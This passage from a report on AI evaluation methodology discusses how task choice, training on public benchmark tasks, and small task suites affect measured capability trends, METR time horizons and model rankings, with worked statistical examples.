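Developers can exploit this sensitivity. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how much benchmark-specific training a model needs to change its rank. The risk is greatest for models that are already competitive, since gains on a few tasks can change the top of a leaderboard.

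### Acceleration in programming and mathematics

The choice of tasks also affects claims about trends over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: its own Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, and checked which best predicted later results, mainly over the next six months.

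Progress had accelerated on three of the four indexes. On those three, the best prediction came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

Epoch points out that the three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers, so the tasks suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures.

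The WeirdML index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change of pace. The other three measures support one another less than they seem to, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the Capabilities Index includes many programming and mathematics benchmarks. None of the four covers work in which success is hard to check. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress accelerated on the kinds of task that companies train on, but very weak evidence about anything else.

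METR's own figures support the acceleration on software, though its size depends on the task suite. Doubling times since 2024 were 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one, both much shorter than the 196-day long-run average.

### Public and private tasks

A task stops being a fair sample of its kind once a system has trained on it. Suppose a system can pass half of the items of some kind, and 15% of the items in a benchmark are in its training data with their answers. If it remembers all of those answers, it scores 57.5% instead of 50%. The best check is to write new items by the same procedure and keep them secret. A large gap between the scores on the public and secret items would be evidence of training on the public ones.

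METR's suite allows a partial version of this check. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, with a request that nobody train on them. In the March note, it recalculated each model's horizon without the published tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, and some models did better on the private tasks alone. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

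Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR has published in full. On four of these tasks, the previous version, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Because the tasks are public, training on them could have produced this jump.

Opus 4.6 may instead have scored well on the RE-Bench tasks because they involve optimising something, which it was also unusually good at in other tests. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. The note's author considers the scores legitimate and thinks the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result for a model near the limit of what the suite can measure.

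METR's data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the public and private tasks differ in the kind of work they involve. The groups are also small, at 34 and 194 tasks. If a model passes about half of each group and the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference in scores could be as much as nine points. So a leak that raised scores on the public tasks by ten points would be hard to detect, and the small changes for the other models don't rule out such a leak.

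Published tasks can become unrepresentative even if they don't leak. In an article for METR, a lead author on the time-horizon paper wrote that companies can train on any task that a program can grade, and do so extensively. A test maker who wants automatically gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance therefore has to build more realistic ones than the companies build for themselves. Keeping the test private prevents a system from memorising the answers, but the system may still have practised on thousands of similar tasks, and will have had much less practice at work that can't be graded automatically.

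### Order, level and rate

Changing the tasks usually affects systems' scores more than their order. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models build data dashboards, is a small example. It reports that removing any one topic left Kendall's τ at 0.857 or higher, which means that at most two of the 28 pairs among its eight models changed places.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) contains a simple explanation. Suppose that a system scores y on a full benchmark and x on some of its tasks, and that

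x = αy + β + ε

Here α is how much the smaller set stretches or compresses the differences between systems, β is how much easier or harder that set is overall, and ε is a deviation particular to each system. If α is positive and the deviations are small, the systems rank in the same order on both sets. Their scores are at the same level only if α is also 1 and β is 0.

For example, suppose four systems score 80, 79, 60 and 40 on the full benchmark, α is 0.8 and β is −10. Without deviations, they score 54, 53.2, 38 and 22 on the smaller set. The order is unchanged, but nobody could tell from the 54 that the best system passes 80% of the full benchmark. If the second system gains a point by luck, it takes first place. Top ranks are fragile because the best systems usually have similar scores.

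Rates of progress depend on α, because a set of tasks that stretches the differences between systems also makes progress look faster. This probably accounts for much of the change in METR's doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.1 doublings longer than that of GPT-4's November 2023 version on the old suite, and 6.5 doublings longer on the new one. The time between the two releases is the same, so the new suite implies a rate 1.27 times as fast. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, which uses more models, shortened by a factor of 1.26.

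When testers replaced some tasks with others of a similar kind, the broad order of systems and the direction of progress stayed the same, but the top-ranked system, absolute scores and speed of progress often changed. This pattern depends on the differences in results staying small, and they grow as the new tasks become less like the old ones. Across Gringras's four safety benchmarks, even the broad order was unreliable.
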